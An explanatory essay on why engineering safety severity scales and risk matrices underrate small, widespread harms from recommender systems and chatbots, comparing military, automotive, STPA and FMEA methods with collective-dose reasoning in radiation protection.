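# Why safety severity ratings miss small, widespread harms from recommenders and generative AI

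## How engineers grade severity, and what content systems do

System safety is the engineering practice of finding the ways a machine could hurt people or destroy property, grading each of them, and removing or reducing the worst before anyone uses the machine. Engineers base the grade on how bad one accident would be and how likely it is. Armed forces, carmakers and chemical plants all work this way.

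Engineers' severity scales give an odd result for content systems, meaning software that selects or produces what people read, watch or hear. These systems include recommenders, which rank existing posts or videos for each user, and generators, such as chatbots and image generators, which produce new material. A fault in the brake controller of a single car can receive the highest grade in the car industry's safety standard, while a social media feed that a billion people open every day receives close to the lowest grade, or none, because almost nothing it does on any one occasion looks like an accident. Some researchers have concluded that recommenders are not a safety matter at all. Whether they are right, or the scales fail to capture real harms, depends a good deal on the details of the grading.

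### The military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E, has the clearest definitions. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, such as a frayed cable. A mishap is an event, or a series of events, that unintentionally kills or injures someone, makes a worker ill, damages equipment or property, or harms the environment. Severity is the size of a mishap's potential consequences, probability is the likelihood that it occurs, and risk combines the two. The standard doesn't define "harm" separately, so the outcomes listed under "mishap" serve as the definition.

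Acceptable risk is whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation, so it is a decision rather than a fixed number. The hazard's rating determines how senior that official must be. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides on the standard's definitions (Rodriguez, 2012), a senior acquisition executive must accept a High risk and a program executive office a Serious one, while the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks without higher approval.

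To rate a mishap, an analyst first assigns it to one of four severity classes. A mishap needs to meet only one of a class's criteria to qualify.

| Severity class | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people possibly in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
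| Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The number of people hurt hardly affects the severity class. It appears only once, as the threshold of three hospital patients in the Critical row, and one death falls into the same class as five hundred. The analyst does add up the costs of repairs, clean-up, injuries and any known fines, but only those that would follow from a single mishap.

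Next comes probability, in levels from Frequent down to Improbable, with a sixth level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. Each level has two descriptions, one for a single item and one for a whole fleet. "Frequent" means likely to occur often in the life of one item, or "continuously experienced" across the fleet. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. The analyst then looks up the combination in a risk matrix:

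| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Most of what a feed does would fall in the right-hand column, for negligible mishaps, if it were entered in the table at all. Even a negligible mishap that happens all the time can rate no higher than Medium, the same as a catastrophic mishap that nobody expects to see. An analyst who counts a billion users instead of one can raise the probability from Remote to Frequent, but adding more users after that doesn't change the rating.

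The matrix does not multiply severity by probability, although people describe the method that way. A textbook chapter, *Definitions and Terminology*, does define risk as the expected value of harm. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and severity *sᵢ*, measured in an agreed unit such as severe injuries, the risk is the sum of *pᵢsᵢ* over all outcomes. This sum has no ceiling, and enough small terms will outweigh a large one. Calculating it requires a common unit of severity, which an analyst using the four classes does not need.

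What counts as one mishap is also open to argument. The definition includes a "series of events", so if a design change costs ten million users a dollar each, one analyst could count a single catastrophic loss of $10 million and another could count ten million negligible losses. It is hard to tell from the definitions which analyst is right.

Severity and probability refer to a unit of assessment, which may be one post, one session, a year of one person's use or a whole population. Changing the unit can move the grade from one end of the scale to the other.

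The scale does not always rate harms from content systems as minor. If a chatbot's answers led to one user's death, the mishap would be catastrophic, in the same class as a failed brake. The dispute would then be about whether the answers caused the death and how likely such a death was.

The standard also generally treats mishaps as accidents, which matters for software of this kind. Rodriguez explains that the drafters added the word "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard to stress that mishaps are typically not planned events. They then made an exception for environmental damage from planned events, so that environmental specialists could use the same method. Exhaust from an engine that is working properly can therefore count as a mishap. The standard makes no such exception for a feed that works as intended and leaves its users angrier, but the environmental exception is a precedent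 for one.

The military standard also treats software differently from hardware. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), who compared six standards for the US road-safety agency in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, points out that software does not fail at random as a worn part does. So for software, the military standard replaces probability with a measure of the program's autonomy and authority. The aviation software standard DO-178C uses severity alone, and Van Eikema Hommes suggests doing the same wherever nobody has valid failure statistics. That is sensible for a flight computer, but for a content system it would remove the only axis that could reflect the number of users.

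Programs can replace the tables with their own versions if their part of the Department of Defense formally approves, but the Department requires those versions to be based on the originals.

### Cars and industrial plant

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, adapts a more general industrial standard, IEC 61508, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). It grades a hazard on three factors: severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the driving situation in which the hazard matters (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). A table combines the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. The rating below A is "QM", for quality management, which requires only ordinary quality control.

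Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, followed this procedure with the standard's first edition. They listed nine hazards and 201 driving situations, graded the combinations, and gave each hazard the worst level it reached. In one case, a driver brakes hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 kilometres an hour and the car does not slow as it should. A crash could kill (S3), the situation is common (E4) and the driver can do little (C3), so the hazard gets a D. Four of the nine hazards got this grade. The grading still takes judgement, and the analysts could not agree on controllability for unintended acceleration.

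The rating in the table depends only on the sum of the three numbers. Ten gives D, nine C, eight B and seven A, and anything lower gives QM. A light injury (S1) can therefore never rate above B, however common and uncontrollable it is. S0 does not appear in the table, which makes it a severity threshold, a level of harm below which an outcome is not a safety matter. One method in the standard puts an event into S0 if it carries less than a ten per cent chance of any injury. That cut-off leaves out little harm when a handful of people are in a car, but it could leave out a great many injuries among a billion users. Exposure does not make up for this, because in the braking example it reflects a share of driving time, not a number of cars.

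These standards list few kinds of harm. A Korean glossary, *ISO 26262 용어*, quotes the car standard's definition of harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". The consultancy Kugler Maag adds that the analysis excludes damage to reputation and costs to manufacturers. On the industrial side, *harm* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, uses nearly the same wording and adds damage to property or the environment. "Health" could arguably cover depression or an eating disorder, but the car standard's example method for grading severity relies on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use for physical trauma.

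Another reason a feed would fall outside the car standard is that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. ISO explicitly excludes nominal performance. A recommender that promotes an infuriating post because people will comment on it has not malfunctioned in this sense. Van Eikema Hommes criticises the restriction even for cars, because two systems can interact dangerously while each works as designed.

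The parent standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers equipment that performs a safety function, such as automatically shutting down a chemical process. Content systems mostly don't perform one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition.

### How recommenders and generators work

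A recommender starts from a pool of candidate items, such as recent posts from accounts that a user follows and posts that similar users liked. For each candidate, a statistical model predicts how likely this user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the items by score:

score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(comment) × *p*(comment) + …

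Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 10. A pleasant post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a comment scores 0.20. A provocative post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.30, so it ranks higher. Real systems use many more signals, including some that lower an item's score, such as a predicted complaint. But the score is still based mainly on predicted engagement, or what people will do with an item, which can differ from what they would say they wanted or what is good for them.

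The user's reaction then becomes training data for the next round of predictions, so the model learns partly from behaviour that its own rankings caused. The same weights apply to everyone, so changing one shifts every feed on the service. That makes the change more like a design defect that triggers a recall than a part that breaks in one car.

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Developers then tune it towards answers that people approve of. In the classic version of this step, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits those choices, usually on the assumption that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

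1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores thus mean that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a higher score for A means that they will probably choose A. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. They may also use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they train on other signals, such as written guidelines and problems with checkable solutions. Approval is a useful but imperfect guide to quality, since people sometimes prefer answers that flatter or agree with them.

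### Diffuse, aggregate, accumulated and epistemic harm

Suppose a video feed keeps each of its users awake ten minutes longer than they intended. This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many people and no one person's share looks serious. On the military scale it would be negligible at most, and an analyst could reasonably say that losing ten minutes of sleep is not an injury and therefore not a mishap.

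The aggregate harm is the total across everyone affected, which here means all the lost sleep and its consequences. A harm that looks uniformly small can include a few very large ones. Among very many tired people, a few may die the next morning in car crashes that would not otherwise have happened. Each death would be catastrophic by the military standard, but no investigator could tell which crashes the feed had caused.

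Accumulated harm comes from repeated exposure of the same person or institution, as when a student loses those ten minutes every night for three years and slowly falls behind at school. Engineers know this pattern from occupational illness. A worker's hearing, for example, can fade over years without any single accident. The military standard counts occupational illness among its outcomes, includes a task for analysing health hazards, and mentions noise standards among the requirements a design may have to meet. A feed, unlike noise, has no measurable dose or agreed limits.

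Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability, individually or collectively, to form true and well-founded beliefs. A reader suffers it if she has seen so many fabricated photographs that she no longer believes genuine ones. Because she has not been injured or lost property, the military and automotive procedures exclude her case before anyone chooses a severity class. The definition of harm in *Definitions and Terminology* could cover her case, since it includes any other "loss of worth" that regulators or stakeholders consider harmful, but a regulator or stakeholder would first have to identify hers as such a loss.

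## The 2016 paper that placed recommenders outside safety

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) gave explicit reasons for leaving recommenders out of safety. They wanted a definition of safety that would fit any software that learns from data, whether it steers a car or picks the next video, but found none that was both precise and general.

### Risk, uncertainty and a threshold

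They defined making a system safe as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harm, a definition adapted from the engineering literature. Risk is the expected severity of an outcome, such as a level of illness, and an analyst can calculate it only by knowing how likely each outcome is. Epistemic uncertainty means not fully knowing those probabilities because of missing information that someone could in principle gather. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces only risk, but a passenger in a self-driving car that wasn't trained on snow also faces uncertainty on the first snowy day.

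The definition also requires an undesired outcome to be severe enough to count as a harm, and this condition determines whether recommenders fall under safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that milder events are "not counted as safety issues".

This threshold applies to each outcome before its harm is multiplied by its probability. Ordinarily, every outcome adds its probability times its harm to the expected total. With a threshold *τ*, only outcomes with harm greater than *τ* count. Suppose *τ* is one lost working day, and each of a feed's billion users loses a hundredth of a working day per year. Together they lose ten million working days, but each user's loss is below the threshold, so the total in the safety analysis is zero. The S0 grade in the car standard works in the same way, whereas the military standard gives even a negligible mishap a rating. AI companies set thresholds too,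 as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its list of severe risks.

Varshney and Alemzadeh write that "single events and sets of events" have costs, which allows a recommender's small harms to be counted together. As with the military standard's "series of events", whether the harm reaches the threshold depends on the unit of assessment. The harm from one evening on the feed falls below it, but the total for all users over a year would exceed almost any threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't say which unit to use for a recommender.

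They then sort applications of machine learning into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Cost of a bad outcome | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-physical systems | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | High, and felt at once | High, because there are too many possible situations to cover in training |
| Decision sciences | Parole, loans, medical treatment | High, and felt almost at once | Often high, because past cases may not resemble future ones |
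| Data products | Advertising, media recommendation, spam filters | Delayed and hypothetical | Low, because there is so much data |

Some of the harms in the middle row are social rather than physical. One project they describe predicted who would repay loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair, because surnames there indicate religion and caste. They treat that unfairness as the real harm from society's point of view. So they were willing to count a social harm as a safety matter, and they excluded data products for other reasons.

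### Are the costs only delayed and hypothetical?

Varshney and Alemzadeh consider a person who sees advertisements for worse-paid jobs and may eventually have a lower quality of life. They call this a "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" and do not consider it a safety issue.

Delay alone is a weak reason to place recommenders outside safety. Their opening definition mentions only the size of a cost, and the word "immediate" appears later, when they apply the definition to machine learning. Other branches of safety cover harms with long delays, such as illness that may appear decades after a worker breathes in asbestos. It also isn't obvious that a refused loan, which they do count, does harm any faster than a missed job.

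The word "hypothetical" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the bad outcome has a small but known probability, and so belongs in the calculation of risk. Or it could mean that nobody knows the probability. Varshney and Alemzadeh define that as epistemic uncertainty, which they want engineers to reduce, and it is hard to reconcile with their claim that data products involve little of it. They could answer that uncertainty doesn't matter when an outcome is below the severity threshold, but somebody has to know roughly how severe the outcome is before placing it there.

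A more sympathetic reading is that almost any product can contribute to somebody's misfortune through a long enough chain of events, and a discipline that counted every such chain would never finish an analysis. One advertisement has only a minor influence on a career, and the person who sees it can look for jobs elsewhere. This reasoning seems right for one advertisement, but it is less convincing for a ranking rule that selects the advertisements millions of people see for years.

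### Do billions of clicks settle the uncertainty?

The other reason is that data is plentiful. Companies can train a recommender on billions of examples, run large A/B tests, and measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks, so Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that "uncertainty is not at the forefront".

In an A/B test, a company randomly divides users into two groups, gives each group a different version of the product, and compares the results. If each group has 100 million users and 5 per cent of users click on an item, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.003 percentage points. The company can therefore detect a tiny change and be confident that the new version caused it.

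But the test measures clicks. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommenders generate profit by increasing engagement, such as views, likes and re-shares. Clicks are therefore a sensible measure of commercial success but a poor measure of harm. If a new ranking makes users angrier and they click more, the test shows an improvement. Collecting more data reduces the random error in the click rate, but it doesn't make clicks a better measure of a user's sleep, mood or beliefs.

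A company could use the same kind of test to look for harm. Suppose that each year 10 in every 100,000 users go to hospital with some condition, and that a new ranking raises the rate by a tenth. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 16 million users in each group for a full year. Large platforms have enough users, but they don't normally have the hospital records or run an experiment for a year.

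Even this test would miss some harms, because it compares two groups living at the same time. If a feed makes a country's politics more hostile, users in both groups live with that hostility, so the difference between them may be close to zero.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also count it as epistemic uncertainty when the training examples come from a different population than the one the system is later used on. A recommender can create this mismatch by changing its own users. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems increasingly shape people's preferences, opinions and behaviour, and that designers rarely allow for it. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), some of them researchers at Meta, built a mathematical model in which recommendations affect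 users' tendency to consume harmful content. In such a model, old click data describe users as they were before later recommendations changed them. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* traces several widely reported failures to the way designers handled this feedback loop between recommenders and users.

Finally, good knowledge of an average can go with a very large total. Machine learning usually minimises the expected loss

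*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)]

where *X* is what the system knows about a case, *Y* is the correct answer, *h* is the model, and *L* is a penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. This is an average per prediction, and developers estimate it by averaging over their examples. With *N* predictions the total expected loss is *N* × *R*(*h*). As *N* grows, the company becomes surer of the average while the total gets bigger. One minute of lost sleep per user per night is a small average, but for a billion users it comes to about 1,900 years of sleep every night. Varshney and Alemzadeh themselves warn that arguments from average losses and large numbers may not fully apply to safety. They also point out that *L* is an abstract measure of error and says little about loss of life or quality of life. Both warnings seem to apply to data products as much as to surgical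 robots.

Practitioners report similar limits. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning, some of whom had worked on recommenders. Participants said their quantitative tests could not capture diffuse and long-term effects, and that after launch they had no rigorous way to find such harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. One research scientist said it was often impossible to tell whether a future harm was 10 or 90 per cent likely.

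Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote before today's chatbots existed, and generative AI fits their scheme awkwardly. A chatbot would count as a data product because it automates an informational product. But users can type anything, and the chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of replies. In that respect it resembles their description of cyber-physical systems, which have too many possible outcomes for training to cover. People also use chatbots to help make medical and financial decisions, which puts some conversations nearer the middle row of the table.

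### The York proposal: psychological harm in, systemic harm out

By 2025 safety engineers were arguing over the same boundary for AI in general, though they now disagreed more about the kind of harm than its size. In *Risk of What?*, a draft from the University of York, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which safety engineers would count psychological harm alongside physical harm but leave out systemic harm. Systemic harm means widespread damage to communities, institutions or social structures, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms.

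Their case for psychological harm relies partly on precedent. Evidence that social media could contribute to depression, disordered eating and distress led governments to rethink what online safety meant, and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". The York group also think that psychologists now have good enough tools to measure these harms. Their examples go beyond abusive messages to include Dora, an automated assistant that the UK's health service tried out for clinical consultations by telephone. Dora could harm clinicians even when working as planned. Researchers who studied it warned that if it took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only difficult ones and might burn out faster.

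The York group sets a low bar for psychological harm, which covers emotional or mental suffering or distress and can be as slight as frustration or sadness. A system is unsafe only if the risk it poses is unacceptable, so an annoying chatbot isn't necessarily unsafe. The York group would assess the risk from small harms that Varshney and Alemzadeh would discard before that stage. Much then depends on the method of assessment, because an analyst who grades each user's frustration on the military scale would still call it negligible and miss the total across all users.

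Their first reason for excluding systemic harm is practical. Safety engineers need to identify a risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as the software, so nobody can find them by testing a model's outputs. The York group call the difficulties they pose for present methods "intractable".

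Their second reason is that the word "safety" would cover too much. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point about the US agency responsible for preventing injuries at work, asking readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off. The York group still count such problems as part of "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI.

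The practical reason for excluding systemic harm should also count against much of the social media evidence that supports the York proposal. Depression that builds up over years of using a feed is slow, indirect and mixed up with family, school and money, and no test of a single output would reveal it. The proposal also covers epistemic harm only when it causes distress, so it leaves out a reader who calmly stops believing genuine photographs.

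Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. Engineers use these diagrams to map what leads up to an unwanted event and what follows from it. The event goes in the middle, as the knot. In their example, it is toxic chatbot output, such as abuse or encouragement of an eating disorder. Causes go on the left, including developers' failure to monitor the system closely enough. The analyst places preventive controls, such as more adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad answers), between the causes and the knot. Consequences go on the right and include major and minor psychological harms. Reactive controls, such as limits on how much a user can interact with the chatbot, go between the knot and the consequences. A fuller version would add the conditions that could make each control fail.

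The York diagram needs no severity score, and it suits toxic output well because an abusive message is a recognisable event at a particular time. It is less suited to a feed that keeps people up for ten extra minutes. An analyst could write "user stays longer than intended" in the middle of the diagram, but this happens millions of times a night while the system is working normally, and the harm comes from the repetition. The diagram has no place to record how often the event has already happened to the same person.

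### Concept creep

Laura Fearnley returned to the subject later in 2025 with Ibrahim Habli, another contributor to the draft, this time without recommending where to draw the line. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. It came to include milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new settings such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

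Fearnley and Habli start from the definition of safety common in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. They find that in AI safety the concept has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and vertically to milder effects on mood and wellbeing. They now place severe psychological injury, such as trauma and burnout, inside the traditional definition. The earlier York draft described psychological risks as something safety engineers had kept at the edges, which suggests that the old boundary was not very sharp.

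Fearnley and Habli list benefits and drawbacks of widening the concept of safety. A wider concept encourages engineers to examine more of what a system does. It also pushes developers to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But it has also led researchers to argue about the purpose of their field, and if everything becomes a safety issue, the word may become too broad to guide anyone. It can also make "safetywashing" easier, where a company presents a general improvement in its model as an improvement in safety. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is progress overall.

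On a severity table, horizontal creep would add columns for new kinds of harm, and vertical creep would add rows for less severe harms or lower the threshold for entry. Neither would change how the table treats the number of people affected.

### Starting from losses

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, avoids much of this dispute by letting the people concerned decide what counts as a loss. It grew out of work by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued in the early 2000s that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact. Leveson and John Thomas later wrote the handbook that most analysts follow. It says losses "involve something of value to stakeholders", a definition quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA (2025)*. Examples include death, injury, property damage and pollution, but other losses can also count. *E-LENS (2025)*,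 a proposal for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, adopts STPA partly because this definition is so broad.

STPA also suits content systems because it can identify hazards even when nothing breaks. Unlike the car standard, it doesn't exclude normal performance, and it doesn't require an estimate of likelihood. Analysts look for system states that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions.

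The four steps might go as follows for a video feed.

Stakeholders, including users, parents and teachers, name loss of sleep (L1). The analyst then describes a hazard that could cause this loss: the feed keeps a user watching after they meant to stop (H1).

The analyst draws a control structure, which shows who controls what. Managers set targets for the product team, the team sets the ranking weights, and the software selects the next video and controls whether it plays. Information flows in the opposite direction. The software receives data on clicks and viewing time, and the team receives A/B test results.

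To identify unsafe control actions, the analyst asks how each action could lead to a hazard. Suppose the software can pause playback and ask users whether they want to stop. This can go wrong in four ways.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Action missing | The software never pauses, although the user set a bedtime |
| Action given, but unsafe | The pause screen shows a preview of the next video and draws the user back in |
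| Wrong timing | The pause comes an hour after the bedtime |
| Wrong duration | Playback restarts by itself after three seconds |

The analyst then writes loss scenarios, which explain why these things would happen. Perhaps the team tested the pause, saw viewing time fall, and removed it. Nobody had told them anything about sleep, so they took longer viewing as a sign of satisfaction. To prevent this, the analyst adds a requirement that the team ask a sample of users about sleep before changing the pause or the weights.

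STPA includes the lost ten minutes from the first step, and no later step removes them for being small. But it offers little help in deciding how much they matter. Managers could also name a fall in revenue as a loss, and the four steps include no way to decide how much revenue to give up for a night's sleep. Hazards are also hard to rank, even though assuming the worst conditions makes them easy to find.

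*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance (2026)* notes that the stakeholders analysts typically consult are designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. That list omits a feed's users and people who never open the feed but are affected by it.

### Trying the methods on machine learning

Several research teams have tried STPA on machine learning alongside an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, an analyst lists the ways each function of a system, or each step in a process, could go wrong. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

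Multiplying the scores can rank small harms higher than the military matrix does. A mild failure that happens constantly and escapes notice might score 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, while a grave one that is rare and moderately easy to catch might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. But a failure with the lowest severity can't score above 100 out of a possible 1,000. Once likelihood reaches 10, another billion users don't raise the score. The scores are also only rankings, so it isn't clear that a severity of 10 is five times as bad as a 2.

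In the interviews with 30 practitioners, Rismani and colleagues also asked for first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for another ten. Participants liked the methods' structure, and many liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses. They were unsure whether an FMEA should put the company's, the users' or society's losses first. They doubted that either method would work for a model that has no fixed use, and one product manager said the processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, so the study is better evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods than about whether the methods work.

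In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) went on to apply both methods to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and using the product to plan a video. Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, they identified 47 possible failures using FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions using STPA, with some overlap.

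The team drew six losses from the artists' and developers' values: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None is a bodily injury, the kind of harm that car engineers grade. The analyses still revealed specific problems. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and the product would then serve artists from those groups badly. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them.

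Rismani and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They did the analyses themselves and checked the results against published work. That check can show that a problem is plausible or already known. Nobody has yet shown that a company using these methods would prevent more harm than one using its ordinary reviews.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later applied STPA to software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system, and text-to-image models for storyboards. The two medical systems could kill, and their lists of losses begin with death or injury. The list for the storyboard models includes neither, but the analysis followed the same four steps. They also identified a cause of losses that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does faster than its safeguards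 change.

They had trouble deciding where to draw the boundary of the image system. "Use of the demo" was too vague for judging whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they limited the system to making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, someone can change the prompt, adjust a filter or decide not to publish. A harm that arises only from millions of images together, such as a general loss of trust in photographs, would need a second, much larger boundary, and it is less clear who would be in control there.

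## Radiation protection: adding up small doses across a population

Specialists in radiation protection have long assessed harm across whole populations. A power station, a hospital or a weapons test may give many people a dose too small for any of them to notice, and doctors can't tell afterwards which cancers it caused. The field still has a unit for the dose and a rule for converting it into expected illness, though specialists have long argued about how far to trust the result.

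### From one dose to a collective dose

The sievert (Sv) is the unit of effective dose, which is the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for the kind of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. An average person receives two or three thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv), a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays.

A very large dose of radiation damages tissue directly, as in a burn. This damage appears only above a certain dose and gets worse as the dose rises. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. On the military risk matrix, a fatal cancer therefore stays in the Catastrophic column whatever the dose, and only its probability changes.

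The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that this probability is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. Halving the dose halves the added risk, but no dose is so small that the added risk disappears. If person *i* receives dose *Dᵢ*, and *a* is the added risk per sievert, then

added risk for person *i* = *a* × *Dᵢ*

expected cases in the population = *a* × (*D₁* + *D₂* + *D₃* + …)

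The sum in brackets is the collective dose, measured in person-sieverts. Because the model is linear, an analyst can calculate the expected number of cases from this sum without knowing how the dose is divided among people.

In *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, ICRP, an independent charity whose advice underlies most national rules, puts *a* at around 5 per cent per sievert. If a million people each receive 1 mSv, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts and the expected number of cases is 50, so each person's added risk is 1 in 20,000. If 10,000 people each receive 100 mSv, the collective dose and the expected number of cases are the same, but each person's added risk is 1 in 200. People usually describe these cases as cancer deaths, which is close enough for a rough calculation, but the 5 per cent strictly measures "detriment", which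 combines cancer with heritable disease.

ICRP sets dose limits to protect individuals. Under its principle of optimisation, it also asks operators to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each dose as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Unlike the military severity classes, this principle makes the number of people exposed something operators have to reduce.

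### Fifty cases that nobody can find

No study could confirm the figure of 50 extra deaths per million. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in July 2026, cites an estimate that 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood. In a group of a million, that is 200,000 deaths, and chance alone would move the number up or down by about 400. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting 50 extra deaths per million at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about a billion people in each of two groups for life.

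The figure comes from extrapolation. Among atomic bomb survivors, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to roughly 100 mSv. Below that, ordinary variation and small biases hide whatever effect there is. Researchers extend the line from higher doses towards zero, and ICRP halves its slope for solid cancers because doses that are low or delivered slowly seem to do less damage per unit.

Some critics of the model think the line should stop short of zero dose, because cells can completely repair the DNA damage from very small doses. The NRC quotes an earlier staff paper that considers such a threshold unlikely, because it would require either that repair be totally effective at those doses or that a single track of radiation be unable to do any damage. The NRC also cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 10 mSv.

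If there were a threshold at 10 mSv, a million doses of 1 mSv would produce no cases instead of 50. Varshney and Alemzadeh's severity threshold affects the total in the same way, but a biologist who proposes a dose threshold believes that doses below it do no harm, whereas theirs leaves out mild outcomes that do happen.

### What ICRP objects to

ICRP advises against estimating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across a large population, such as a million people. It recommends collective dose for comparing technologies and protective measures, mainly for workers, but calls it "inappropriate" for projecting risk. It also advises against adding up very low doses over long periods.

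Suppose a plant can repair a pipe with 20 workers who receive 5 mSv each, or with 60 workers who receive 1 mSv each. The collective doses are 0.10 and 0.06 person-sieverts. The larger crew is the better choice by this measure whether the risk is 5 per cent per sievert or 1 per cent, because the same coefficient applies to both options. A forecast of deaths, however, depends on the coefficient's value. If the true coefficient at very low doses is a fifth of the assumed one, the forecast is five times too high. For a large population, the forecast can be alarmingly high even when the coefficient is doubtful.

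ICRP's objection is therefore about what people can learn from the summed dose, and doesn't imply that a small dose to many people is unimportant. ICRP still lists the number of people exposed among the things to reduce, and ICRP (2021) again called collective dose a valuable tool for optimisation.

### The American dispute over low doses

In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The order said they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", the American Institute of Physics reported. One complaint was that nuclear plants had to protect people against doses below natural levels. The order asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, under which a regulator would only need to check whether a dose was above or below a set level.

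The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal to keep using a linear model to set dose limits but delete the ALARA principle from its rules. It kept the linear model because it concluded that no alternative had enough scientific support for use in regulation, and that the evidence did not establish a threshold for cancer. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, requiring operators to take stronger measures as individual doses pass set levels below the limit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the proposal as potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

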